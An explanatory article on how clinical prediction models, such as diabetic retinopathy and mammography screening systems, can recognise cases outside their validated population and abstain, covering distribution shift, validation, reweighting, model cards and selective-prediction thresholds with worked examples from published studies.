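# How AI Models Can Recognize Cases Outside Their Validated Population and Abstain

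## Why a model gives confident answers about cases it was never tested on

A predictive model is a program that takes a description of a case, such as a photograph or a set of blood results, and returns a number, usually the probability of some outcome. Developers fit it to past examples and then measure how often it is right on a particular group of people. Its *validated population* is the people, equipment and settings for which they have reliably measured its performance. An ordinary model returns a number for any input in the right format, whether or not the case belongs to that population. To *abstain*, or give no prediction, it needs a way to detect the cases it should not answer and a rule for what happens to them. Most of the evidence on how well this works, and most of the law, comes from medicine.

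### Five test cases

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors call the damage diabetic retinopathy. They can often prevent loss of sight if they find it early, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Suppose a company builds a model to read these photographs. For each one the model returns the probability that the patient has retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist, and the clinic refers everyone who scores 0.5 or more. The company validated the model on adults with diabetes, used one type of camera throughout, and left out photographs too poor to read. The model did well. Now five new photographs arrive:

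1. a blurred photo of an adult with diabetes;
2. a sharp photo of a 15-year-old with diabetes;
3. a sharp photo of an adult with diabetes, taken with another camera;
4. a sharp photo of an adult with diabetes who also has a rare eye disease, one absent from the model's labels (the outcomes it learned to tell apart);
5. a sharp photo of an ordinary adult with diabetes, taken with the usual camera, whose retinopathy is on the borderline between mild and serious enough to refer.

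Only the fifth patient clearly belongs to the validated population. The model returns a probability for all five.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes screening at a community health centre in Moga, India, where human graders judged the photographs of 50 out of 686 eyes impossible to grade. The software accepted 46 of those 50 as gradable. Twenty-one of the 50 eyes had cataracts, which cloud the lens and blur the photograph.

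### How an input becomes a probability

A classifier, meaning a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, first computes a score and then converts the score into a probability. The simplest version has one input, *x*. It multiplies *x* by a weight *w*, adds a constant *b*, and puts the result through the logistic function:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *wx* + *b*

Suppose every training input lay between −2 and 2, and training settled on *w* = 2 and *b* = 0. The model then gives a probability of 0.5 for an input of 0, 0.88 for 1, and 0.98 for 2. Training examples near all three inputs give these probabilities some support. For an input of 10, *z* = 20 and the probability is about 0.999999998, but no training example was anywhere near 10. The real relationship might flatten out at 3, or reverse, and the training data could not have shown it. The formula extends the same line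 and has no term that compares 10 with the range from −2 to 2. In this example, inputs farther outside that range are also farther from the point where *p* = 0.5, so the probability becomes more extreme even though there is less evidence to support it.

When there are several possible outcomes, a model usually converts its scores to probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed outcomes, even if the right answer isn't on the list. In *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared their own method with a standard classifier of this kind, which they built to sort retinal photographs into nine categories (eight conditions and "normal"). When they gave the classifier a disease outside those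 categories, an unusable photograph or a scan from a different kind of eye instrument, it still had to pick one of the nine, and in the examples they show, it gave its wrong answer a high probability.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of neural network has the same problem as the one-variable logistic formula, even with millions of weights. ReLU networks are built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every outcome's score is a straight-line function of the input. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a last region and stays there. From then on, the scores change at constant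 but different rates, so the gap between the highest score and the rest widens without limit, and softmax pushes the probability of the highest-scoring outcome towards 1. The proof requires that no two outcomes have identical weights within a region, a condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate.

Adjusting the output afterwards does not help. Dividing all the scores by a constant only slows the rise in confidence toward 1, and a rule that rejects low-confidence answers accepts these inputs because their confidence is high. The problem comes from the architecture, and some other classifiers do not have it. Hein and colleagues also showed that networks whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples return nearly equal probabilities for every outcome when the input is far from all those examples.

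The theorem does not directly cover photographs, because it relies on scaling an input up without limit and pixels have a maximum brightness. The evidence for images is experimental and less extreme. In the same paper, one network was trained to sort small colour pictures into ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its top probability averaged 0.95 on new pictures of those ten kinds and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of them. Despite this drop, a cut-off low enough to accept 95% of the animal and vehicle pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

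### What the usual measurements can miss

Developers normally divide their examples into three parts. They fit the model on the training data, use the validation data to choose settings such as thresholds, and hold back the test data for a final measurement. "Validation" here means tuning, whereas the clinical term "validated population" refers to measuring performance. Wang and colleagues randomly split 10,034 photographs into 6,016 for training, 2,008 for validation and 2,010 for testing. The weakness of a random split is that the test photographs come from the same clinics and cameras as the training photographs and met the same inclusion criteria. The F1 score combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive calls that are right. Their standard classifier had an average F1 score of 92% on the test data, 81% on photographs of the same nine categories from another source,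 and 65% on photographs with early or unclear signs.

Medical studies often report a model's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it marks as positive, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it marks as negative. Both depend on the threshold that separates positive from negative and on which people are counted. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) reports a sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy of 90.2% among patients whose photographs allowed a diagnosis and 52.7% among all patients.

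A third measure, *AUROC*, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it stays the same if every score rises or falls together, even though such a shift can make a fixed threshold unsuitable. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites in London without letting it affect care. AUROC was 0.98, the same as in their earlier study of stored images. But with a threshold set on mammograms from about 2016, the system would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team had to reset the threshold after about two weeks.

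*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients given a probability of 0.8, for example, about 80% should have the disease. Like the other measures, calibration describes only the group in which it was checked. If that group was all adults, the result doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are accurate for a 15-year-old.

### One threshold, three machines

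The test case with the unfamiliar camera closely resembles one in Swiss breast screening. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 stored mammograms from three types of machine. The product scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and they counted scores of 23 or more as suspicious on every machine.

| Machine | Mammograms | Median score | Cancers marked suspicious | Sensitivity | Specificity |
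|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 11,773 | 10 | 67 of 74 | 90.5% | 76.9% |
| GE | 5,136 | 8 | 19 of 21 | 90.5% | 77.6% |
| Philips | 5,764 | 3 | 23 of 35 | 65.7% | 95.4% |

On the Philips machine, the software missed 12 of 35 cancers. Radiologists had found 33 of the 35 through normal screening, so most had visible signs. Lowering the threshold to 16 for that machine alone raised the number the software detected to 27, but detection was still worse than on the other machines.

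The study included few cancers, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on the Philips machine is wide, from 48% to 81%. The team also chose its thresholds on the same mammograms it used to measure performance, and each site had only one machine at a time, which makes differences between machines hard to separate from differences between sites. The evidence for the gap in scores is much stronger. After adjustment for age, breast density and medical history, Philips mammograms scored about ten points lower on average. Blum and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on too few Philips images. An executive at the product's maker had told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but differences in image processing could also be responsible. The product was licensed for all three machines, and the radiologists did not know at first that its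 scores meant different things on each.

The problem also occurs outside mammography. In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) cite a chest X-ray model whose specificity at one fixed threshold ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

### Three kinds of shift

What went wrong is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model is used on and those its developers used for training or validation. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) defines a shift as any change in the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which describes how often each combination of input *x* and true outcome *y* occurs. The change can take several forms, sometimes at once.

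New cameras or younger patients may change the distribution of input images, P(*x*). In the textbook case, the probability of each label for a given image, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same, so a perfect model would be unaffected. But a real model has learned P(*y* | *x*) only approximately, and only for images like those in its training data.

The outcomes may also become more or less common, so that P(*y*) changes while diseased and healthy eyes look as they did before. The model's sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, but its probabilities are no longer calibrated. Suppose 30% of the patients in the eye model's validation needed referral, and the model is then used in a population where 5% do. The odds that a patient needs referral, before anyone looks at a photograph, drop from 3:7 to 1:19. When the model gives a patient a 0.5 probability of needing referral, the true probability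 is now about 0.11.

A new case may also have an outcome that the model was not built to predict, as with the patient who has the rare eye disease. Recalibration cannot fix this because the model has no output for the right answer.

It can be hard to tell from a model's scores alone whether the images have changed or the disease has become more or less common. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the two changes can affect a model's outputs in similar ways, and that the remedy for one may do harm if the other is the cause. In the Swiss data, screening found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 mammograms on the Philips machine and 5.3 on the Siemens machine, but anyone who looked only at the Philips machine's low scores might have concluded that its patients had less cancer.

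A shift affects a whole stream of cases, but a single unusual case can appear without one. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a drifting population calls for a response such as retraining the model or taking it out of use, whereas with an isolated outlier, people usually assume that the model still works and only that one answer is unsafe.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain: the input is close to the boundary between outcomes, where the evidence supports either one, or it is far from the training data. The adult with borderline retinopathy is an ambiguous case of the first kind. The training data include many such eyes, some of which needed referral and some of which did not, so a probability near 0.5 is a fair answer, and more photographs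 of the same kind would not resolve the uncertainty. The 15-year-old, the adult photographed with another camera and the adult with the rare disease are unfamiliar cases, for which new data could help. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a health-care model with an added outlier test that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. The blurred photo is usually both ambiguous and unfamiliar, because blur destroys the detail that would decide the case and the company's validation included no photographs like it.

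A measure of uncertainty that detects ambiguous cases can fail to detect unfamiliar ones. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) used retinal photographs that clinicians had graded from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced). They ran each photograph through a network many times, switching off random parts of the network on each run, and used the spread of the answers to measure its uncertainty. The most uncertain photographs were mostly from the grades on either side of the line between healthy and diseased. These were grades 0 and 1 when the network had to separate grade 0 from the rest, and grades 1 and 2 when the team moved the line up one grade. The team then fed the networks about 49,000 everyday pictures with no eyes in them. Uncertainty was higher on average for these pictures, but it was also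 high for so many retinal photographs that the measure could not cleanly separate the two groups.

A model can also be accurate on unfamiliar cases. The same team's networks, trained on photographs from the Kaggle collection, did better on Messidor, a collection not used in training. Their AUROC for detecting any retinopathy was 0.94 on Messidor and 0.89 on new Kaggle photographs. The eye-screening model might likewise read the 15-year-old's photograph correctly. The reason to abstain is that nobody has measured how accurate it is for patients like this one, and the probability it returns cannot replace that measurement.

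## What the validated population is

When a company describes its eye-screening model as "validated for adults with diabetes", it could mean any of four groups of cases. The groups overlap, but a patient can easily belong to one and not another.

### Four boundaries

The *training distribution* is the distribution that the model's training examples came from. The *validation sample* is the set of cases on which the company measured performance. The *intended use* is the company's statement of the patients, users and conditions the model is for. The *region of accuracy* is the set of cases on which the model actually performs well. Nobody can observe this region directly, and developers learn about it only through the cases they test.

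The validated population depends mainly on the validation sample, and includes only the kinds of case that the sample contains in large enough numbers.

Suppose the company trained its model on sharp photographs of adults from hospital archives, all from the usual camera. It then validated the model in primary care clinics, where it excluded people who had already had laser treatment on the retina. It declares the model suitable for "adults with diabetes" and names no camera. The five test cases and two more patients then fall as follows:

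| Case | Like the training data? | Like the validation sample? | Within the intended use? | Is the model accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photo | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| 15-year-old | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Another camera | No | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Rare eye disease | No | No | Yes | Not for the rare disease |
| Borderline retinopathy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right about half the time |
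| Adult with laser scars | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Adult with scars from an eye injury | No | No | Yes | Unknown |

The patient with the eye injury could match the demographics of the patients the company tested. She might be a 50-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, and her photo might be sharp and taken with the usual camera. But the model's input is the photograph, and no photograph in the training or validation data had scars like hers.

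Real systems show the same mismatches. The Philips mammograms in the Swiss study were within the product's licence but outside its region of accuracy. The retinal networks that Leibig and colleagues tested did well on a collection they had not learned from. A patient can also resemble the validation sample and still get poor predictions. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) built a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, tested it on 60,998 hospital stays, and searched 91 patient characteristics for combinations on which it did worse. Its AUROC was 0.986 overall but 0.81 among 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 weak subgroups they found involved a combination of characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would have missed them.

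### How a population is specified

In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) define a population as a group of people, such as those of a certain age or with a certain disease, and a setting as the place of use, such as a hospital or a family doctor's practice. They consider it wrong to call a model "validated" without saying for whom and where. Their example is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built and tested it in Manchester. Those results have limited value for a London hospital, and a later study in Australia and New Zealand adds little for a British user, though it would be very useful to an Australian one.

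Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) go further in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, concluding that no model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time. In practice, this means a claim of validation needs a place and a date as well as a description of the patients. Taken literally, the conclusion would leave no population for which a model could safely answer.

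The closest real counterpart to the eye-screening model is IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind that decision. The trial admitted people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. Participants were 22 to 84 years old and came from ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The authorization covers adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. For some products, the declaration also covers equipment. FDA's *Indications for Use* form for EyeArt, another retinopathy system, names three camera models.

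Some exclusions happen after enrolment. The IDx-DR trial's accuracy figures exclude 73 of the 892 people who completed it, because the reference grading was incomplete or the software rejected their photographs. Of those 73 people, 48% had a clouded lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with 10% of the 819 who remained. The reported sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% therefore describe a group with clearer eyes overall than the full group who completed the trial.

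Prevalence, the share of people who have the condition, is also part of the specification. About 24% of the 819 had retinopathy beyond the mild stage, partly because the team had deliberately recruited some people at higher risk. The rate was 32% among these 319 higher-risk people and 19% among the other 500. With the trial's sensitivity and specificity, about 75% of positive results are correct when 24% of patients have the condition, but only about 33% are when 5% have it.

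### Present in the data but not validated

The 819 people in the IDx-DR analysis included 12 Asian participants and three American Indian or Alaska Native participants. A list of the groups in the trial would include both, but each group had too few participants to estimate accuracy reliably, even if the system made no mistakes.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact solution:

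upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 patients without an error, the bound is 9.5%. The usual shortcut, the *rule of three*, divides 3 by the number of patients and gives 10%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, for drug side effects, that the rule applies to subgroups by age or sex as well as to whole studies. With no errors in 12 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 22%, and with none in three patients, it could be as high as 63%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 patients without an error.

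These are best cases, since a single error raises the bound. For sensitivity, *n* counts only patients who have the disease, so if 5% of a group has it, a study needs about 600 members of that group to include 30 who do. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but they had only 12 Asian participants, and only some of those had the disease, so their statistical test had little chance of detecting one.

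A model's performance on a small subgroup can also look better than it is. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample, and the model seemed to perform substantially better on them than on white patients. The gap shrank when the researchers compared Black and white patients with similar characteristics, which suggests that much of the gap came from which patients were in the data.

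Developers can plan for this by recruiting enough people in each important subgroup. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, some studies do so, while others only report each subgroup's result with a confidence interval. The interval shows how uncertain the result is, but if it is wide, the study has not validated the model for that subgroup.

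### Testing the model on new patients

The direct way to extend the validated population is *external validation*, in which researchers collect cases from the new population, run the unchanged model on them and compare its answers with the true outcomes. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps, from assembling a high-quality dataset to judging whether the predictions are clinically useful.

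*CHILDSTAR* has already done this for patients like the 15-year-old, with a different product. It tested the retinopathy software Cybersight AI on 1,274 people with diabetes, aged 3 to 26, at a hospital in Dhaka, and compared it with a certified human grader. For retinopathy serious enough to refer, specificity was 98.9% (95% confidence interval 98.3% to 99.5%). Sensitivity was 84.2%, but its interval ran from 67.8% to 100%, which implies that only about 19 participants had retinopathy that serious. The study therefore shows that the software rarely refers young people needlessly, but it included too few serious cases to establish how often the software misses someone who needs a referral.

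An average over the new patients can also mislead. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) used records of 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals to predict death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure. They built a model on data from four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this so that each hospital was the test set once. A separate neural network, trained only on the development data, measured how closely each new patient resembled the patients in those data.

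The model did worse at four of the five hospitals than on its own held-out patients. At three of these, the gap shrank or vanished when the team reweighted the new patients to resemble the original ones, which suggests that the model still worked for familiar patients. At the fourth, a gap persisted, which suggests a problem with the model itself. Prediction errors were much higher for the least familiar patients at every hospital. At one hospital, errors rose slowly with unfamiliarity and then jumped in the most unusual tenth of patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the model tested there could still be used at the hospitals it came from if a detector withholds its predictions for very unusual patients. They acknowledge that no clear line separates similar patients from different ones, so the number of patients who get no prediction depends partly on the chosen cut-off.

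### Estimating performance from existing data

A clinic that lacks the time or outcome data for external validation can instead reweight the results of an earlier validation. Suppose the eye model is wrong for 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of older patients, and that 80% of the validation sample was under 65. The model's overall error rate in that sample is 7%. At a clinic where only 40% of patients are under 65, the expected rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%. This is equivalent to giving each older patient in the sample a weight of 3 and each younger patient a weight of 0.5.

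Sperrin and colleagues recommend this kind of reweighting when there is a "validation gap", a difference between the people a model was tested on and the people it will serve. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) applies the idea to training by shifting the training data towards a population known only from published summary statistics.

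Reweighting becomes harder when the original hospital knows the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to test. If doctors mostly test people who look ill, the model's errors among tested patients don't represent its errors among all patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents a method that corrects for both this selective testing and the difference between the two hospitals' patients. The method needs descriptions of the new hospital's patients but not their outcomes.

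Let *X* be a patient's recorded characteristics and *L* the size of the model's error for that patient. *D* is 1 if the original ("source") hospital knows the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The average error at the new ("target") hospital is then

E_target[*L*] = E_source[ (*p*_T(*X*) / *p*_S(*X*)) × (*D* / π(*X*)) × *L* ]

The first fraction compares how common such patients are at the target and source hospitals, and equals 3 for the older patients in the example. The second fraction corrects for missing outcomes. In it, π(*X*) is the chance that the source hospital has the outcome for such a patient. If the hospital has outcomes for only a quarter of its older patients, this correction makes each of those patients count four times as much.

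The formula holds under four assumptions:

1. Among source patients with the same recorded characteristics, whether the hospital knows the outcome is unrelated to what the outcome is.
2. Patients with the same characteristics have the same chance of each outcome at both hospitals.
3. Every kind of patient at the source hospital has some chance of a known outcome.
4. No kind of patient is overwhelmingly more common at the target than at the source, so every kind at the target must also occur at the source.

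The data cannot show whether doctors chose whom to test based on something they did not record, or whether the same characteristics carry the same risk in both places. The 15-year-old fails the overlap requirement because the validation sample has no teenagers, so *p*_S is zero for them and no weight can make up for their absence. The same is true of a camera that the company never used.

The formula is unstable when used directly, because a few rare patients can get enormous weights. Ulichney and Coston instead fit a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error from a patient's characteristics, and average its predictions over the target patients. They then correct this average using the weighted differences between predicted and actual errors for the source patients. With this "double machine learning" approach, the remaining bias depends on the errors in the second model's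 predictions multiplied by the errors in the weights, so it is small when both are fairly small.

The researchers tested the new estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. The source hospital had roughly average patients. One target hospital had younger patients and more African American patients, another had more white patients, and the third had older patients and more of unknown or "other" ethnicity. The researchers kept the real patient characteristics but simulated the outcomes, with higher risk for older people, so that they had a true answer to compare with. They then hid about 70% of the source outcomes, with older patients' outcomes more likely to be hidden. The new estimator had the least bias at all three targets. Its advantage in total error was less consistent. A method that corrected only for the differences in patients did about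 as well at one hospital, a method that corrected only for missing outcomes did about as well at another, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank.

When the outcomes were real laboratory results, the methods gave different estimates, and there was no way to tell which was most accurate because untested patients had no results. In further simulations, the estimator became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcomes, or when patients with the same characteristics had different risks in the two places. The estimator is therefore useful for deciding whether a new hospital looks safe enough for a trial, but it cannot replace outcomes from that hospital.

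### Which way the errors lean

Reweighting cannot help with a kind of patient who is missing from the data. *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model does with such patients. The team, all at the FDA, trained networks to classify chest X-rays by the patient's sex, race, age group and COVID status. For development they used only Black and white patients in their 40s and 60s, and they kept everyone else for later tests. They chose these two races because only Black and white patients were numerous enough in every age group.

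The method takes three X-rays from patients of the same subgroup and blends them in many proportions. The network classifies each blend, and the researchers count how many it places in the same class as the three originals. They did this for 50 sets of three in each of 16 subgroups. On real X-rays from familiar subgroups, the networks were about equally accurate for both classes in most tasks. On the blends, they assigned a disproportionate share to one "preferred" class in each task: COVID-negative, white, female, and patients in their 60s.

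This lean largely predicted the errors on unfamiliar patients. In the familiar subgroups, the networks correctly identified about 64% of both COVID-negative and COVID-positive patients. In the unfamiliar subgroups, they correctly identified 76% of COVID-negative patients but only 57% of COVID-positive ones. AUROC barely changed, so a developer looking only at AUROC would have missed the increase in undetected infections. When the networks predicted the race of patients from groups absent from development, they labelled 71% as white. The lean was slight or absent when a patient was unfamiliar in only one respect, such as age.

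A developer can run this analysis before release without recruiting anyone new. The direction of error is especially important in screening, because a bias towards "healthy" means missed disease. But the analysis can't show how often the model will be wrong, how far its accuracy extends, or whether it can safely answer for a particular patient. The evidence also comes from only one type of network and one collection of X-rays.

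### Writing the limits down

A clinic can respect a model's limits only if the maker states them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed an influential format for this, the *model card*, a document of one or two pages that accompanies a trained model. The card lists the model's primary intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope section, and one of the paper's sample warnings is "for use on black-and-white images only".

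The card also has a section for factors that could change performance: groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and environments such as poor lighting. Developers list the relevant factors and the ones they tested, and explain why the two lists differ. In the sample card for a smile detector, the relevant factors include race, skin type, camera and lighting, but the developers had tested only age and gender, so a reader can see where the validated population ends.

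Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty, and that standard formats were unlikely to prevent misleading cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still uses the same three fields for intended use, but what developers write in them is often too general to act on. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found out-of-scope statements that ruled out safety-critical systems, or "production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". A clinic couldn't use either statement to decide whether to run the model on a particular patient. The law imposes additional duties for medical devices.

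### Checking the declared criteria

If the declaration is specific, a program can check each case against it before the model runs. The program compares the patient's date of birth, the list of diagnoses and the camera model, which the image file often records, with the declared criteria. The system abstains if the case fails any criterion. This check needs no training data, and the system can give a reason for every refusal.

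It catches the 15-year-old if the recorded date of birth is correct, and the unfamiliar camera only if the maker has listed the approved cameras, as EyeArt's maker did. It correctly lets through the adult with borderline retinopathy, who belongs to the validated population.

The blurred photo gets through because patient records don't show whether a photo is clear enough to read. Image quality has to be measured, and IDx-DR has a separate algorithm for that. The patient with the rare disease also gets through if no doctor has diagnosed it yet. The same thing happened with more common conditions in the IDx-DR trial. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 26 had changes that can indicate macular degeneration. All of them met the entry criteria. The system reported no significant retinopathy in six of the 11 and 13 of the 26, so it did not refer them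 to a specialist who might have found the other problem.

Missing data is another weakness. Even in that closely supervised trial, race was unknown or withheld for 38 of the 819 people. A gate that treats a blank as a failure excludes eligible patients, while one that treats it as a pass admits ineligible ones. The choice is especially difficult for a criterion such as "not previously diagnosed with retinopathy". A patient with no diagnosis on record may be healthy or may have been diagnosed at another clinic, and the program cannot distinguish the two without more information.

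A gate is also wrong wherever the declaration it relies on is wrong. In the Swiss study, a gate that checked the machine's make against the product's licence would have let through every Philips mammogram.

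## Abstaining when the model is likely to be wrong

An adult with borderline retinopathy meets the declared criteria, but the model's answer for that patient is little better than a guess. The model gives many of these cases probabilities near 0.5, so its output can be used to identify them.

### Coverage and selective risk

A *selective predictor* combines an ordinary predictor with a rule for deciding, in each case, whether to give its answer or abstain. Usually it abstains when a *confidence score* falls below a threshold. The score is a number meant to rank cases by how likely the answer is to be right. For a classifier, the most common score is the highest probability it gives to any outcome. If the eye model gives a probability *p* that a patient needs referral, its confidence is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger.

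*Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Let *g* be 1 for a case the system answers and 0 for one it declines, and let *e* be 1 if the predictor is wrong about the case and 0 if it is right. With E standing for the average over all cases,

coverage = E[*g*]

selective risk = E[*e* × *g*] / E[*g*]

Suppose the eye model reads 1,000 photographs and gets 100 wrong. The clinic withholds the answers for the 200 photographs with the lowest confidence, and these contain 70 of the errors. That leaves 30 errors in 800 answers, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 3.75%. If the clinic had picked the 200 photographs at random, it would have removed only about 20 errors, and the risk would still be about 10%. A perfect ranking would have put all 100 errors among the 200. A person now has to read all 200 withheld photographs,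 including the 130 that the model got right.

Repeating the calculation for every threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*, which plots selective risk against coverage. With a perfect ranking, this model's curve would stay at zero up to 90% coverage and then rise, because only 900 of its 1,000 answers are correct. At 95% coverage, at least 50 of its 950 answers (5.3%) must be wrong.

### Chow's rule

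The curve shows the available trade-offs but not which one to choose. Ruggieri and Pugnana trace the classic answer to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs *d*. If the most likely outcome for a case has probability *m*, answering with that outcome is wrong with probability 1 − *m*, so its expected cost is 1 − *m*. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − *m* is greater than *d*, so the model should

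abstain when *m* < 1 − *d*

If *d* = 0.1, an error is as bad as ten abstentions, and the model should abstain whenever its highest probability, *m*, is below 0.9. The eye model would then answer only if *p* is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The expected loss from answering is 0.05 at *p* = 0.95, half the loss from abstaining, and 0.3 at *p* = 0.7, three times the loss from abstaining. With only two outcomes, *m* is never below 0.5, so the model should always answer if *d* is 0.5 or more.

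The same reasoning applies in screening, where a missed disease is usually worse than a needless referral. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a missed case, 0.2 for a needless referral and 0.1 for abstaining. If *p* is the probability of disease, answering "no referral" has an average penalty of *p*, which is less than 0.1 when *p* is below 0.1. Answering "refer" has an average penalty of 0.2 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 0.1 when *p* is above 0.5. The model should therefore abstain when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5, a range that is no longer symmetrical around 0.5.

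Chow's rule assumes the true probabilities are known, but a model only estimates them. In the earlier example of a clinic where far fewer patients need referral than in the company's validation, an estimated probability of 0.95 corresponds to a true probability of 0.70. With *d* = 0.1, the model answers even though the expected loss from answering is three times that from abstaining.

Penalties for errors and abstentions can also be hard to set. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is difficult to assign a meaningful penalty to either a mistake or a handover. Developers therefore often fix a maximum selective risk and look for the highest coverage that meets it, or fix a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk.

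### Choosing a threshold on held-out cases

To set a confidence threshold that meets a target for coverage, the share of cases the model answers, developers need only the model's confidence scores on cases kept out of training, not the true outcomes. To answer 80% of cases, they set the threshold at the 20th percentile of those scores. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) shows that with *n* held-out cases, the chance that true coverage falls more than ε below the target is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). For 1,000 cases and a shortfall of five percentage points, that upper limit is 0.7%.

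A target for selective risk requires true outcomes and more caution, because a threshold can look good on the held-out cases by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for this:

1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence.
2. Pick a threshold in the middle of the range and count the errors among the cases at or above it.
3. From that count, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, which answers more cases. If not, try a higher one. Keep halving the range until it closes.

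With *k* errors among *n* answered cases, the upper bound is the value of *b* that solves

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n*−*j*) = δ / *s*

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate is *b*. On the right, δ is the chance of failure that the developers accept, and *s* is the number of thresholds they try. They divide by *s* because every extra threshold is another opportunity for a lucky result. With *k* = 0 and a single threshold, the equation reduces to the formula behind the rule of three.

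If the 1,000 photographs in the worked example are the held-out cases, the search takes ten steps. For 30 errors in 800 answers and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error rate is about 5.8%. The company observed an error rate of 3.75%, but this evidence is not enough for it to guarantee a rate of 5% or less.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Their network misclassified about 6.5% of new pictures when it answered every time. They set thresholds on about 5,000 pictures, with δ at 0.001, and checked them on another 5,000. With a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the new pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. The error rate stayed below the bound for all six targets they tried.

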